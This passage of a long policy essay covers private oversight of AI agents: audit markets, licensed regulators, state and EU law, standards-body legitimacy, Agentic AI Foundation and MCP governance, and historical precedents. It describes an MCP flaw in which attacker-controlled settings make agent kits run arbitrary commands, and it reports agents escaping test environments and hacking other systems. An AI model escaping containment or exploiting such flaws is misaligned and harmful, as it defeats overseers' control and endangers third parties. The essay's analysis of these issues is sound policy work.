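Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, the first firm to offer AIUC-1 audits. Desai objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also warns that customers may mistake a report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships and independent review of the auditors' work.

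Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, made a similar case in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), arguing that a credible audit market protects the public and also stops careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Both firms would profit from such rules. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, as Desai discloses. Rules that favour established qualifications could keep out cheaper competitors, as well as small research groups that know more about AI models than about accounting. Larger firms are interested too. The accounting firm EY, for example, published advice for company directors, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), within six weeks of the signing.

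Desai's criticism is still right about the accord's text. The allegations about Delve's auditors suggest that the danger is real even in a market with professional standards, licensed firms and peer review, and the accord has none of these safeguards. Qualifications would help most if they tested knowledge of both models and auditing, since, as Desai acknowledges, neither is enough alone.

### Licensed private regulators

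The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose a more ambitious role for private companies in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which develops their 2019 paper. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators.

Suppose the government decides that AI purchasing agents may make a seriously wrong payment at most once in a million orders. One private regulator might require human approval above a certain amount, while another might test the agents continuously and allow larger payments. The two would compete for customers on cost and convenience. If agents overseen by one regulator exceeded the limit, the government could fine that regulator or withdraw its licence.

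Private regulators could afford scarce engineers and change their methods faster than a legislature could. Clark's company would be a customer of these regulators, so it has an interest in rules that are cheap to follow. The proposal also keeps the issuer-pays arrangement and relies on the government to punish leniency. To do that, the government would have to measure outcomes itself, but most evidence about an agent's failures is in its developer's logs. If serious failures are rare, a lenient regulator might also go unnoticed for years.

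Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a game-theory model, *Both Eyes Open*, to study the incentives governments give private regulators. They found that paying regulators only when they caught unsafe behaviour could backfire, because developers would learn to adjust to how hard the regulators looked, leaving the regulators little reason to improve. They recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money when the government finds unsafe behaviour that the regulators should have caught. The government would need to be able to recheck the regulators' work, as the engineering colleges did with Gujarat's auditors.

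#### What the states have enacted

State legislators have taken up a related idea, the independent verification organisation, which is a private body that checks whether an AI developer meets safety standards. Three states passed laws on outside audits in 2026, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised legislators on several of the bills.

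| State | Law | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 813 | Asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for verification organisations |
| California | AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from offering or conducting audits |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires developers of the most capable models to have an independent audit every year |
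| Virginia | HB 797 | Tells a legislative commission to study licensing for verification organisations |

Illinois comes closest to creating a regulatory licence, because developers there will need an auditor's report whether or not anyone trusts it. The law partly guards against this by setting requirements for the auditor's access to evidence and for publishing results. Publication at least lets the public criticise a poor report.

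The supply of auditors is another problem. In the opinion column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) objects that Illinois has required an audit by a profession that does not exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a similar criticism of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, which depends on certified assessors and test methods that nobody has yet developed. When a law requires audits before there are enough competent auditors, less competent firms can easily enter the market. California's register should make it possible to identify and remove these firms, if the state checks more than their paperwork.

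#### Whether a safe harbour recreates the licence

SB 813 was originally a much stronger bill. In its early 2025 form, California's attorney general would have licensed private organisations to certify developers, and certified developers would have had a legal defence, called a safe harbour, against claims for injury or property damage. Transparency Coalition's account of the enacted law describes the working groups but mentions no safe harbour.

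Supporters of safe harbours reasonably argue that a developer has little reason to volunteer for a demanding inspection if it gets nothing in return. Courts have also not settled what counts as reasonable care for an AI agent, so a certificate could give both developers and victims a clearer standard.

Developers could buy certification for the liability protection and ignore the inspection. In an invented example, a developer's agent has a 2% yearly chance of causing $100 million in damage for which the developer would be liable, an expected cost of $2 million a year. Safety work costing $600,000 would halve the risk and reduce the expected cost by $1 million.

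Now suppose that any licensed certifier's approval removes three-quarters of the liability. The developer's expected cost falls to $500,000, and halving the risk would save only $250,000, so it no longer pays to do the work unless the certifier requires it. The certificate saves the developer $1.5 million a year whether or not the certifier requires the work. It therefore acts like Partnoy's regulatory licence, but provides protection from lawsuits instead of access to investors.

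A narrower safe harbour would do less damage. The law could withdraw the protection if the developer misled the certifier or changed the agent after the test, or if victims proved that the certifier had been careless. But victims could prove carelessness only if they had access to the certifier's files. Making careless certifiers pay part of the damages would give them a stronger reason to refuse bad applicants. As the rating agencies showed in 2010, certifiers might instead refuse to issue opinions at all, and a government that had made those opinions compulsory would be under pressure to give in.

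### The European route

The EU's AI Act gives public authorities more power than the American accord does, but private bodies still play a large part. European standards organisations, in which companies participate, write technical standards for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. Once the EU formally adopts a standard, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A regulator can still challenge the system, so the presumption protects developers less than a safe harbour would.

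Under the EU's AI Act, most developers of high-risk systems can assess themselves. Others, such as developers of AI that is part of certain medical devices, need an assessment by a notified body, the same kind of private company that approved PIP's implants. The Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the developers they assess, but the developers still pay them. The furniture maker's purchasing agent would ordinarily need no certificate, because buying hinges isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The standards are late, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that depend on them.

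The general-purpose models that agents run on come under separate rules. Developers of the most capable models who sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The first report on a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Unlike the White House accord, the code gives a public body the information it needs to question a private evaluator's findings.

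The Commission can also act without a certifier. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, over agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

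These cases may depend on an exemption in the Act for research, testing and development before a product goes on sale. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests in which the agents broke out. If they are right, the Commission's powers would be weakest during development, when companies run new agents that no outsider has examined.

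## Who has a voice in industry standards bodies

When a law presumes that any system following an industry standard is acceptable, the people who write the standard gain some of the power of lawmakers. A protocol can have a similar effect without any law. If most software firms connect their products to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a firm that dislikes part of it has to accept that part or lose business. Parliaments can point to elections as grounds for accepting their rules, but a committee of engineers from competing companies needs another source of legitimacy.

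### Three tests of legitimacy

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two grounds for legitimacy. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people bound by a rule had a say in it, and output legitimacy on whether the rule solves their problem. Vivien Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on the process between input and output: how open decision-makers are, whom they listen to and whether they answer for the result.

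Suppose a standards body requires purchasing agents to ask for confirmation before placing any order ten times larger than usual. The rule passes the input test if hinge suppliers and furniture makers helped to choose it alongside agent developers. It passes the throughput test if the body published its drafts, disclosed which members sell confirmation software and gave reasons for rejecting comments. It passes the output test if fewer mistaken orders, such as one for 40,000 hinges, go through and genuine orders are not delayed much.

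Schmidt argues that strong output can make up for weak input, and the reverse, but that good procedure can't replace either. Bad procedure can discredit both. This matters for industry bodies, which often defend themselves by pointing to open meetings and published minutes.

Even in a standards body open to everyone, those who get involved early may have the most influence. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied who has influence in private bodies such as ISO, partly by surveying companies in the United States and Europe. Technical skill was necessary but not sufficient. Companies had more influence when they heard of a proposal early and presented a common position. Latecomers can usually change only the details of a draft, because reopening the basic design would waste everyone else's work. Both conditions favoured European companies in product standards,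 because their national standards bodies passed on information and settled domestic disagreements, while hundreds of American standards organisations competed with one another. American companies had the advantage in accounting, where the United States had the strong central rule-maker.

### ICANN and the sale of .org

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit that coordinates internet domain names, is the best-known multistakeholder body. In such bodies, companies, civil society, technical experts and sometimes governments share decisions. To change policy on general endings such as .com and .org, a working group that anyone can join drafts a proposal and collects public comments. A council then votes on it. The council includes the companies that run and sell domain names, business users and non-commercial users. If a large enough majority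 of the council approves, ICANN's board can reject the proposal only by a vote of more than two-thirds.

Governments advise ICANN's board, which can reject their advice. The body that represents individual internet users chooses one of the board's 16 voting directors. Since 2016, when the US government gave up its supervisory role, the participating groups have been able to act together to remove directors.

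This process played little part in the most controversial decision about .org. A non-profit called Public Interest Registry had run .org since 2003, and its contract limited price rises to 10% a year. In June 2019 ICANN removed the limit when it renewed the contract, although most of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change. ICANN treated the renewal as a contract negotiation, so it did not need a working group or a council vote.

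In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell the .org registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. More than ten million addresses ended in .org, many of them belonging to charities and campaign groups. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Wikimedia Foundation, the Girl Scouts of the USA and hundreds of other organisations objected. They feared that an owner seeking profit would raise prices and be more willing to suspend a group's address when a government complained. Members of the US Congress and two United Nations human rights experts also raised concerns.

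There was a serious case for the sale, which would have given the Internet Society a large endowment for its work on internet access. Ethos also offered to limit price rises to an average of 10% a year for eight years. Under that limit, the wholesale price of an address could still have risen from about $10 to about $21, which most charities could afford. But charities would still have needed their addresses after the limit expired.

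The registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control. In April 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, urged ICANN's board to refuse. He supervised ICANN because it was a Californian non-profit, and had already demanded documents from it. The board refused on 30 April, citing the registry's change from a non-profit into a company answerable to investors and the $360 million of debt the deal would have placed on it. The board had been questioning the registry for months and might have refused anyway, so nobody can say how much Becerra's letter mattered. The owners of .org addresses had no vote on the sale, but they succeeded by campaigning from outside and because the contract let ICANN refuse.

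### Forty initiatives and the people they were meant to protect

ICANN's critics included well-known organisations with lawyers and press officers. The farm and factory workers whom many multistakeholder initiatives exist to protect usually have neither. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examined 40 international initiatives that set standards affecting human rights, covering products such as palm oil, timber, coffee and clothing. One of them was Social Accountability International, whose standard the Karachi factory had supposedly met three weeks before the fire. The research began at Harvard Law School in 2010, and the team interviewed hundreds of people, observed meetings and analysed more than 1,500 pages of procedures.

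Nearly all the initiatives that disclosed who sat on their governing bodies included both industry and civil society. Only 13% included people from the affected groups, such as farm workers or communities near mines, and none gave them a majority. The other civil society members could rarely represent them. Reforms generally needed a majority or consensus that included companies, and a company that opposed a reform could delay it until smaller organisations ran out of time and money.

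Remedies were also weak. Of the 40 initiatives, 27 had a procedure for complaints. Among them:

- seven published the outcomes of particular complaints;
- six formally offered complainants any help, such as an advocate;
- three required the harmed person's views to count in choosing the remedy.

A worker could therefore complain and still never learn whether anyone had won a similar case. Most of the initiatives also did not require unannounced inspections. MSI Integrity concluded that such bodies were useful for learning and building trust but had failed to hold companies to account, and that governments should never treat them as a substitute for regulation.

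The study is better evidence of how these bodies work than of their effects. A missing complaints procedure is a defect, but a count of such procedures can't show whether workers in certified factories were better or worse off than other workers. MSI Integrity found that existing research on that question was sparse and mixed. Only one of the 40 initiatives was specific to technology.

Bennett Freeman, who helped found or govern four of the initiatives, replied in a post for Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic that it was too early to give up on them. The four were meant to supplement governments that could not or would not act, and the abuses they prevented are hard to count. Freeman has a personal stake in their reputation, but he concedes some of the central criticisms, such as that the Fair Labor Association, which covers clothing factories, suffered from having no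 trade unions on its board. He and MSI Integrity both want binding law alongside voluntary schemes, and they mostly disagree about whether reform is worth the effort.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that hosts shared software projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Anthropic contributed MCP, the payments company Block contributed an agent called goose, and OpenAI contributed a format for instructing coding agents. A year later the Agentic AI Foundation listed ten projects, including the Agent2Agent Protocol. Under American tax law, the Linux Foundation is a business association rather than a charity, and it exists to promote its members' common interests.

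The Agentic AI Foundation grew from 146 member organisations in February 2026 to 190 in May, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026), and to 305 in October. A member's say in decisions depends largely on how much it pays. The table shows the Agentic AI Foundation's published dues for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Others pay up to $20,000 more.

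| Tier | Dues | Place on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (eight members, now closed) | $350,000 | One guaranteed seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | A shared seat, filled by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | None listed |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and public bodies) | Free | None, and no vote |

The eight Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each also appoints one member of the technical committee, which reviews projects that want to join. David Nalley, who chairs the governing board and works for Amazon Web Services, wrote in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) that the aim was to keep important technologies out of the "proprietary control of a few companies". At that time, one person from Shopify represented all the Gold members.

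No membership tier gives a vote to users, workers or third parties as such. A hinge supplier with 40 employees could become a Silver member for $10,000, including the required Linux Foundation membership. It could then join working groups and nominate people for committees. A trade union could apply to be an Associate. According to TechIntelPro, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports has done so. Companies that mainly use agents have more say. JPMorgan Chase and American Express, for example, are Gold members and can help elect someone to the board.

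In October, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced the Gates Foundation as a new Gold member and NIST as a new Associate. The Gates Foundation brings a different outlook to the Gold tier, though it shares a seat with banks and software companies. As an Associate, NIST has no vote, which may suit a public agency that wants to avoid endorsing a private body's decisions.

Büthe and Mattli's finding about early arrivals suggests that October was late to join. By February the board had appointed the technical committee, chosen subjects for seven working groups, including identity and agent commerce, and picked the groups' leaders from the Platinum and Gold tiers. Newer members have had trouble getting involved. In June, Pineda (2026) admitted on the foundation's behalf in *A Stronger Voice* that the route from wanting to contribute to doing so had "stayed foggy". The foundation has since let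 Silver members chair working groups.

When the foundation published its fees, a participant on a web standards mailing list called it "a pay for access model". In *Agentic AI Foundation*, Cornejo (2025) replied that other standards bodies also charge fees, mostly to pay their staff. That is a fair defence of charging dues, but it doesn't justify linking votes so closely to them.

#### Who decides what goes into MCP

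The project's maintainers, not its paying members, decide which changes to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to accept. According to MCP's governance document, maintainers hold their positions as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. The board seat that a company can buy with a Platinum membership therefore doesn't give it a vote on changes to MCP.

Anthropic's staff nevertheless hold the two most powerful positions. David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky are the Lead Maintainers, and either can veto any decision. Lead Maintainers serve "for life", according to the Model Context Protocol's description of roles. Delimarsky was promoted in April 2026, when Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services also joined the Core Maintainers, the group that votes on changes (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). Its other members include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

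Only the Lead Maintainers can propose a change to the Model Context Protocol's governance structure. Two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must then approve it, but the Lead Maintainers appoint them and can remove them. The Linux Foundation company that legally houses the project must also agree, which is the main outside check. Anyone wanting to comment may have only five days. According to a Model Context Protocol proposal, the maintainers considered allowing about 30 days but judged that excessive for a group that meets every two weeks. Five days may be enough for an engineer who follows the project daily, but a consumer group that has to consult its members would probably miss the deadline.

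### Who could demand a safer design

In April 2026 a dispute over security tested these arrangements. An agent often uses MCP to reach a program on the same computer, called a local server. The agent's software starts that program by running a command, which it normally reads from a settings file. MCP's official software kits run whatever command they receive. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the kit reports an error, but only after running it. An attacker who can change the settings, for example through a poorly protected web form, can therefore make the computer delete files or reveal passwords.

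OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes how the company's researchers used this behaviour to run commands on six live commercial platforms. They had found the problem the previous November and repeatedly asked Anthropic to fix its root cause, according to Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic’s MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim*. They wanted the official kits to accept only commands that were on an approved list or that a server's developer had declared in advance. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that this was the only word Anthropic put on the record. Most of the rest of its reported position comes from OX Security.

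The maintainers' reply is stronger than that one word suggests. This feature exists to start local programs, so it has to run commands. The Model Context Protocol's security policy warns that the connection "is not a sandbox", meaning it doesn't confine the program it starts. CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the developers of several related tools hold that whoever builds an application must keep untrusted text out of its settings. TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reported that they also argue a universal standard should not limit what developers can run.

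The maintainers had dealt with a related danger earlier. In *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, Delimarsky (2025) proposed that applications offering one-click installation get the user's explicit consent before running any command, and the project adopted the rule. Consent helps someone at their own computer but does little for a company whose public website passes a stranger's text to its server.

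OX Security's remedy would also have been incomplete. Two projects had already tried approved lists, and OX Security's researchers got around both, partly because an approved program could run other commands. Still, few application developers had tried to filter commands at all. If 200 projects each had to add a filter and 90% did it well, 20 would remain exposed. Even an imperfect check in the official kits would reach every project that installed the update. OX Security also sells protection against this kind of attack, which gave it a reason to stress the danger but no reason to want the root cause fixed.

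Nobody outside the maintainers' group could require even a formal decision on the request. OX Security took its complaint to Anthropic, which turned it down, according to Tom's Hardware, although the protocol had belonged to the Linux Foundation's new body since December. Companies whose servers were exposed had no right to appeal to the foundation's board. Anthropic did change the project's security guidance to advise caution with local connections, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. Application developers and their customers bore the burden of acting on that advice.

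### What openness gives outsiders

MCP is much more open than most of the private schemes that govern agents. Anyone can read and use the specification for free. Anyone can also propose a change in writing, under a process that the Model Context Protocol (2025) blog introduced that July, and the maintainers are supposed to record their decisions and reasons publicly. An outsider with a good idea has a better chance of changing MCP than of changing Visa's directory of approved agents. But a proposal needs a maintainer to sponsor it, and a new working group needs the backing of two Core Maintainers or one Lead Maintainer.

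An open process works well when outsiders report mistakes that the maintainers also regard as mistakes. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) describes an automated search that found 1,265 potential security risks in ten MCP software kits. The researchers reported 26 of them, chosen at random. MCP's developers acknowledged 20 and treated five as high priority, and the maintainers invited the researchers to add their tools to the project's own conformance tests. OX Security may have fared worse because it challenged a design that the maintainers had chosen, while these researchers mostly reported software that handled the specification badly.

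The maintainers can make large changes when they want to. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains that the July 2026 specification broke with the earlier design to make MCP easier to run across many servers. The foundation can adapt too, and in September Surtani (2026) announced a new entry stage for young projects that could not yet meet the foundation's requirement of wide use.

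MCP does best on the output test, at least for the companies that adopted it. OpenAI and Anthropic, though competitors, jointly developed an extension that lets tools display forms and charts inside a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code all support it, so a developer can write such a tool once instead of several times. People harmed by a security failure may judge the output differently, and nobody in the foundation's voting structure represents them as a group.

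### Why the right to leave is weak

MCP's licence lets anyone fork the code, which means copying it, changing it and publishing the result. Defenders of open projects regard this as the final safeguard, because maintainers who ignore their users may lose them to a fork.

Leaving a protocol costs more when its value comes from other people using it. Suppose a company's agents trade with 100 partners through MCP, and each connection is worth $1,000 a year. A fork with a safer but incompatible design would save the company $15,000 a year in security costs. If only 30 partners have moved to the fork, the company keeps $70,000 of trade by staying on MCP. If it moved, it would have $30,000 of trade plus the $15,000 saving, which is $25,000 less. Moving becomes profitable only once at least 43 partners have moved. All 101 companies might prefer the fork and still stay on MCP because each is waiting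 for the others. Running both protocols would keep every connection, but the company would have to maintain two systems and still bear MCP's security costs.

A company such as OpenAI or Google could move to a different standard and bring developers with it, because they would follow its hundreds of millions of users. A threat to leave is therefore less credible from small firms and users, who have no other influence, than from companies that already have seats on the foundation's board.

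Some forks avoid the problem by staying compatible with the original. In late 2014, leading contributors to Node.js, a widely used system for running web software, were unhappy with the control that one company, Joyent, had over it. They published their own version, io.js, which ran most existing programs unchanged, so users could switch without waiting for anyone else. Within a year the two versions had merged under a new foundation with more open governance.

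The check that OX Security wanted could work similarly, because it concerns how a computer starts a local server, not the messages agents exchange. A developer could add it to a copy of an official kit and still trade with everyone. But the copy would protect only the applications whose developers chose it, and someone would have to update it for every new release. The developers who broke away from Node.js could maintain their copy because they had been writing much of the original. A hinge supplier that learns its software vendor uses the unmodified kit can only ask the vendor to switch.

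## Private oversight that has worked and the conditions it needed

The hinge supplier has little leverage over its software vendor, but private bodies have sometimes forced much larger companies to change. Fire insurers got manufacturers to have their electrical goods tested, and browser makers pushed one of the largest sellers of website certificates out of that business. Nuclear operators set up inspections that could get a manager fired, and clothing brands set up inspections that could lose a factory its customers. The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also began after a disaster, but it had much weaker powers and achieved less.

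### Fire insurers and Underwriters Laboratories

In the early 1890s, American fire insurers were paying for fires caused by electric wiring, which few people knew how to judge. William Merrill, an electrical engineer who had inspected installations at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, persuaded insurers to back a small testing laboratory. It opened in 1894 and grew into Underwriters Laboratories (UL). UL tests a sample of a product against a written standard, and if the sample passes, the manufacturer can use UL's mark. Inspectors later visit the factory unannounced to check that its products still match the sample.

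The insurers would lose money if UL approved a dangerous switch, so they wanted accurate results. They could also charge more to insure a building full of untested equipment, or refuse to cover it. Within a few decades manufacturers' fees covered UL's costs, which made it an issuer-pays certifier, but insurers kept a formal role into the 1960s.

Electrical codes and federal workplace rules came to require approved equipment, so UL's mark became a way to meet a legal requirement. In 1988 the federal workplace safety agency opened this work to competing laboratories, which let manufacturers choose among them. UL moved its testing business into a for-profit company in 2012. That company listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2024, though a non-profit kept control. Insurers' losses no longer put direct pressure on UL, but the federal agency can still withdraw UL's recognition.

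Nobody can say how many fires UL prevented, because building codes and wiring practice improved over the same period. Manufacturers could also cheat on UL's tests. In 1980 the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric disclosed that the company had used deceptive practices to get UL listings for its circuit breakers, which were already in many American homes.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

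In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the companies running American reactors created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) drew on more than a hundred interviews and credited INPO with a large part in transforming nuclear safety. The title refers to the companies' dependence on one another, since another bad accident at any plant could have ended the whole industry.

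In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described how INPO worked and considered whether oil companies could copy it. Every two years, a team of about 20 people spent two weeks at each nuclear site. About two-thirds of the team were on loan from the industry, but no evaluator could come from the company being inspected. INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 companies and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting.

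The companies paid for INPO according to how many reactors they owned. Its 2010 budget was $99 million for 104 reactors, or about $950,000 per reactor. INPO could therefore match industry salaries, which government inspectorates often can't.

GAO, Congress's audit office, noted in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that INPO has no legal authority over the plants. INPO's power came partly from the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage at the plants. The insurer could look at INPO's grades and charged highly rated sites less. Its board would also have considered withdrawing cover from a company that left INPO, and by 2011 no company had left.

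The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also backed INPO. From 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some staff were sleeping on the job. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When its owner submitted a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it. Several top executives lost their jobs, and after that other companies took INPO seriously.

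Outsiders saw very little of this, because INPO keeps its grades and reports confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that the NRC could withhold INPO's safety reports from the public, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). INPO had a reason for secrecy, because the reports relied on candid comments from plant employees. But GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had not issued a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The NRC still carried out its own inspections, and its inspectors at each plant had to read INPO's evaluations.

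Emergency shutdowns and workers' radiation exposure fell a great deal over INPO's first 30 years. The NRC was also regulating more strictly after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The system also missed some problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaks had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel, which GAO called the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. A task force concluded in *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* that the regulator, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on earlier experience.

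### Browser makers and Symantec

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and the website owner usually chooses the authority and pays any fee. A browser accepts a certificate only if it traces back to an authority on the browser's list. If the browser's maker removes an authority from the list, visitors to sites that use its certificates see a full-page security warning.

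In January 2017 a researcher posted a list of suspicious certificates issued by Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, to a public Mozilla mailing list. By then many certificates were in logs that anyone could search, and after an earlier incident Google had required Symantec to log all new ones from June 2016. The investigation that followed the post found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about security weaknesses at those organisations, according to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017).

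Google's engineers said at least 30,000 certificates were affected, while Symantec admitted to 127 and called Google's figure exaggerated. The browser makers could act without a court ruling. Mozilla agreed to match Google's timetable (Rapid7, 2017). In April 2018 Chrome stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and that October it began to reject nearly all the rest. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for about $950 million and a stake in the buyer.

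The phased timetable protected website owners, who had done nothing wrong but had to replace their certificates. Replacing them was easy because any other authority's certificate worked the same way. Google had a possible conflict of interest, because it had announced its own certificate authority that same January. A commercial motive is less plausible because the evidence was public and because Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the decision as a consensus among browser makers, which included the non-profit behind Firefox.

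### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and two international union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories. The brands paid for it in proportion to how much they bought from Bangladesh. Brands and unions had the same number of seats on the steering committee, and the International Labour Organization supplied a neutral chair.

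Engineers working for the Accord inspected each factory for structural, fire and electrical hazards. Unlike most factory auditors, they published every report, along with a repair plan and the factory's progress. If a factory refused to make repairs, every member brand had to stop buying from it. The brands also had to make sure their suppliers could afford the work, for example through loans or higher prices for their goods.

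Brands made their threat to leave much stronger by acting together. Suppose repairs cost $300,000, and a factory earns $100,000 a year from each of four brands. Losing one brand would cost the factory $100,000 a year, and it may soon find another customer. But if all four threaten to leave at once, it could lose $400,000 a year, so it has good reason to pay for the repairs.

The unions could also take a brand to binding arbitration. In 2016 they brought two cases to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, accusing brands of not doing enough to get their suppliers' factories repaired. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs. By the end of the first agreement in 2018, the Accord reported that factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards identified in its first inspections, although most factories were well behind schedule.

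A separate scheme run by North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs by the end of 2018. It did not give unions an equal vote or a comparable right to arbitration, but like the other scheme, it published its findings and made its members drop factories that refused to make repairs. Those shared features may have mattered more than arbitration. The comparison is rough because the two schemes covered different factories and each reported its own results.

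The Bangladeshi state had a weak inspectorate and gave the Accord little help. After 2018, court orders and government pressure led the Accord to hand over its local work, which passed in 2020 to a new council on which factory owners also had seats.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the chemical industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, responded in 1989 by making all its members adopt Responsible Care. The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each member set its own targets and sent in a yearly assessment of its own progress, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and a decade after the programme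 began the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using reports that factories must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated each facility's expected emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

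Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. From 1990 members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This difference was statistically significant in the main models but not in models that compared each firm with itself over time. Few firms joined or left during the period, so those models had few changes in membership to analyse. King and Lenox therefore advised caution about saying that membership made firms worse, but were more confident that it had not made them improve faster. They suggested that membership may have made poor performers harder to tell apart from good ones.

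Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. Members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members sped up, which makes it less likely that the programme helped both groups. Later estimates for 1988 to 2001 put pollution at members' plants about 16% above that of comparable plants.

For accidents, by contrast, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership cut the likelihood by 69%, or about three fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants. A second method gave an estimate less than a quarter as large, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Members may have worked harder to prevent accidents because an explosion makes the news and embarrasses the whole industry, while a steady leak usually doesn't.

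The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents either. These results don't rule out a small benefit. One likely reason for them is that the certifiers examined each company's management system, much as ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers do for AI, and a company with good procedures can still pollute.

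In *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), the trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, reports continuing progress, including a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. The report gives no figures for non-members, and King and Lenox's study shows why that comparison matters.

### What the successful cases had in common

| Case | Who paid | Who could punish | What outsiders could see | Public power behind it |
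|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL | Insurers, then manufacturers | UL, insurers and building inspectors | Standards and approved products | Electrical codes and workplace rules |
| INPO | Nuclear operators, per reactor | Other chief executives and the mutual insurer | Almost nothing | A regulator that could close plants |
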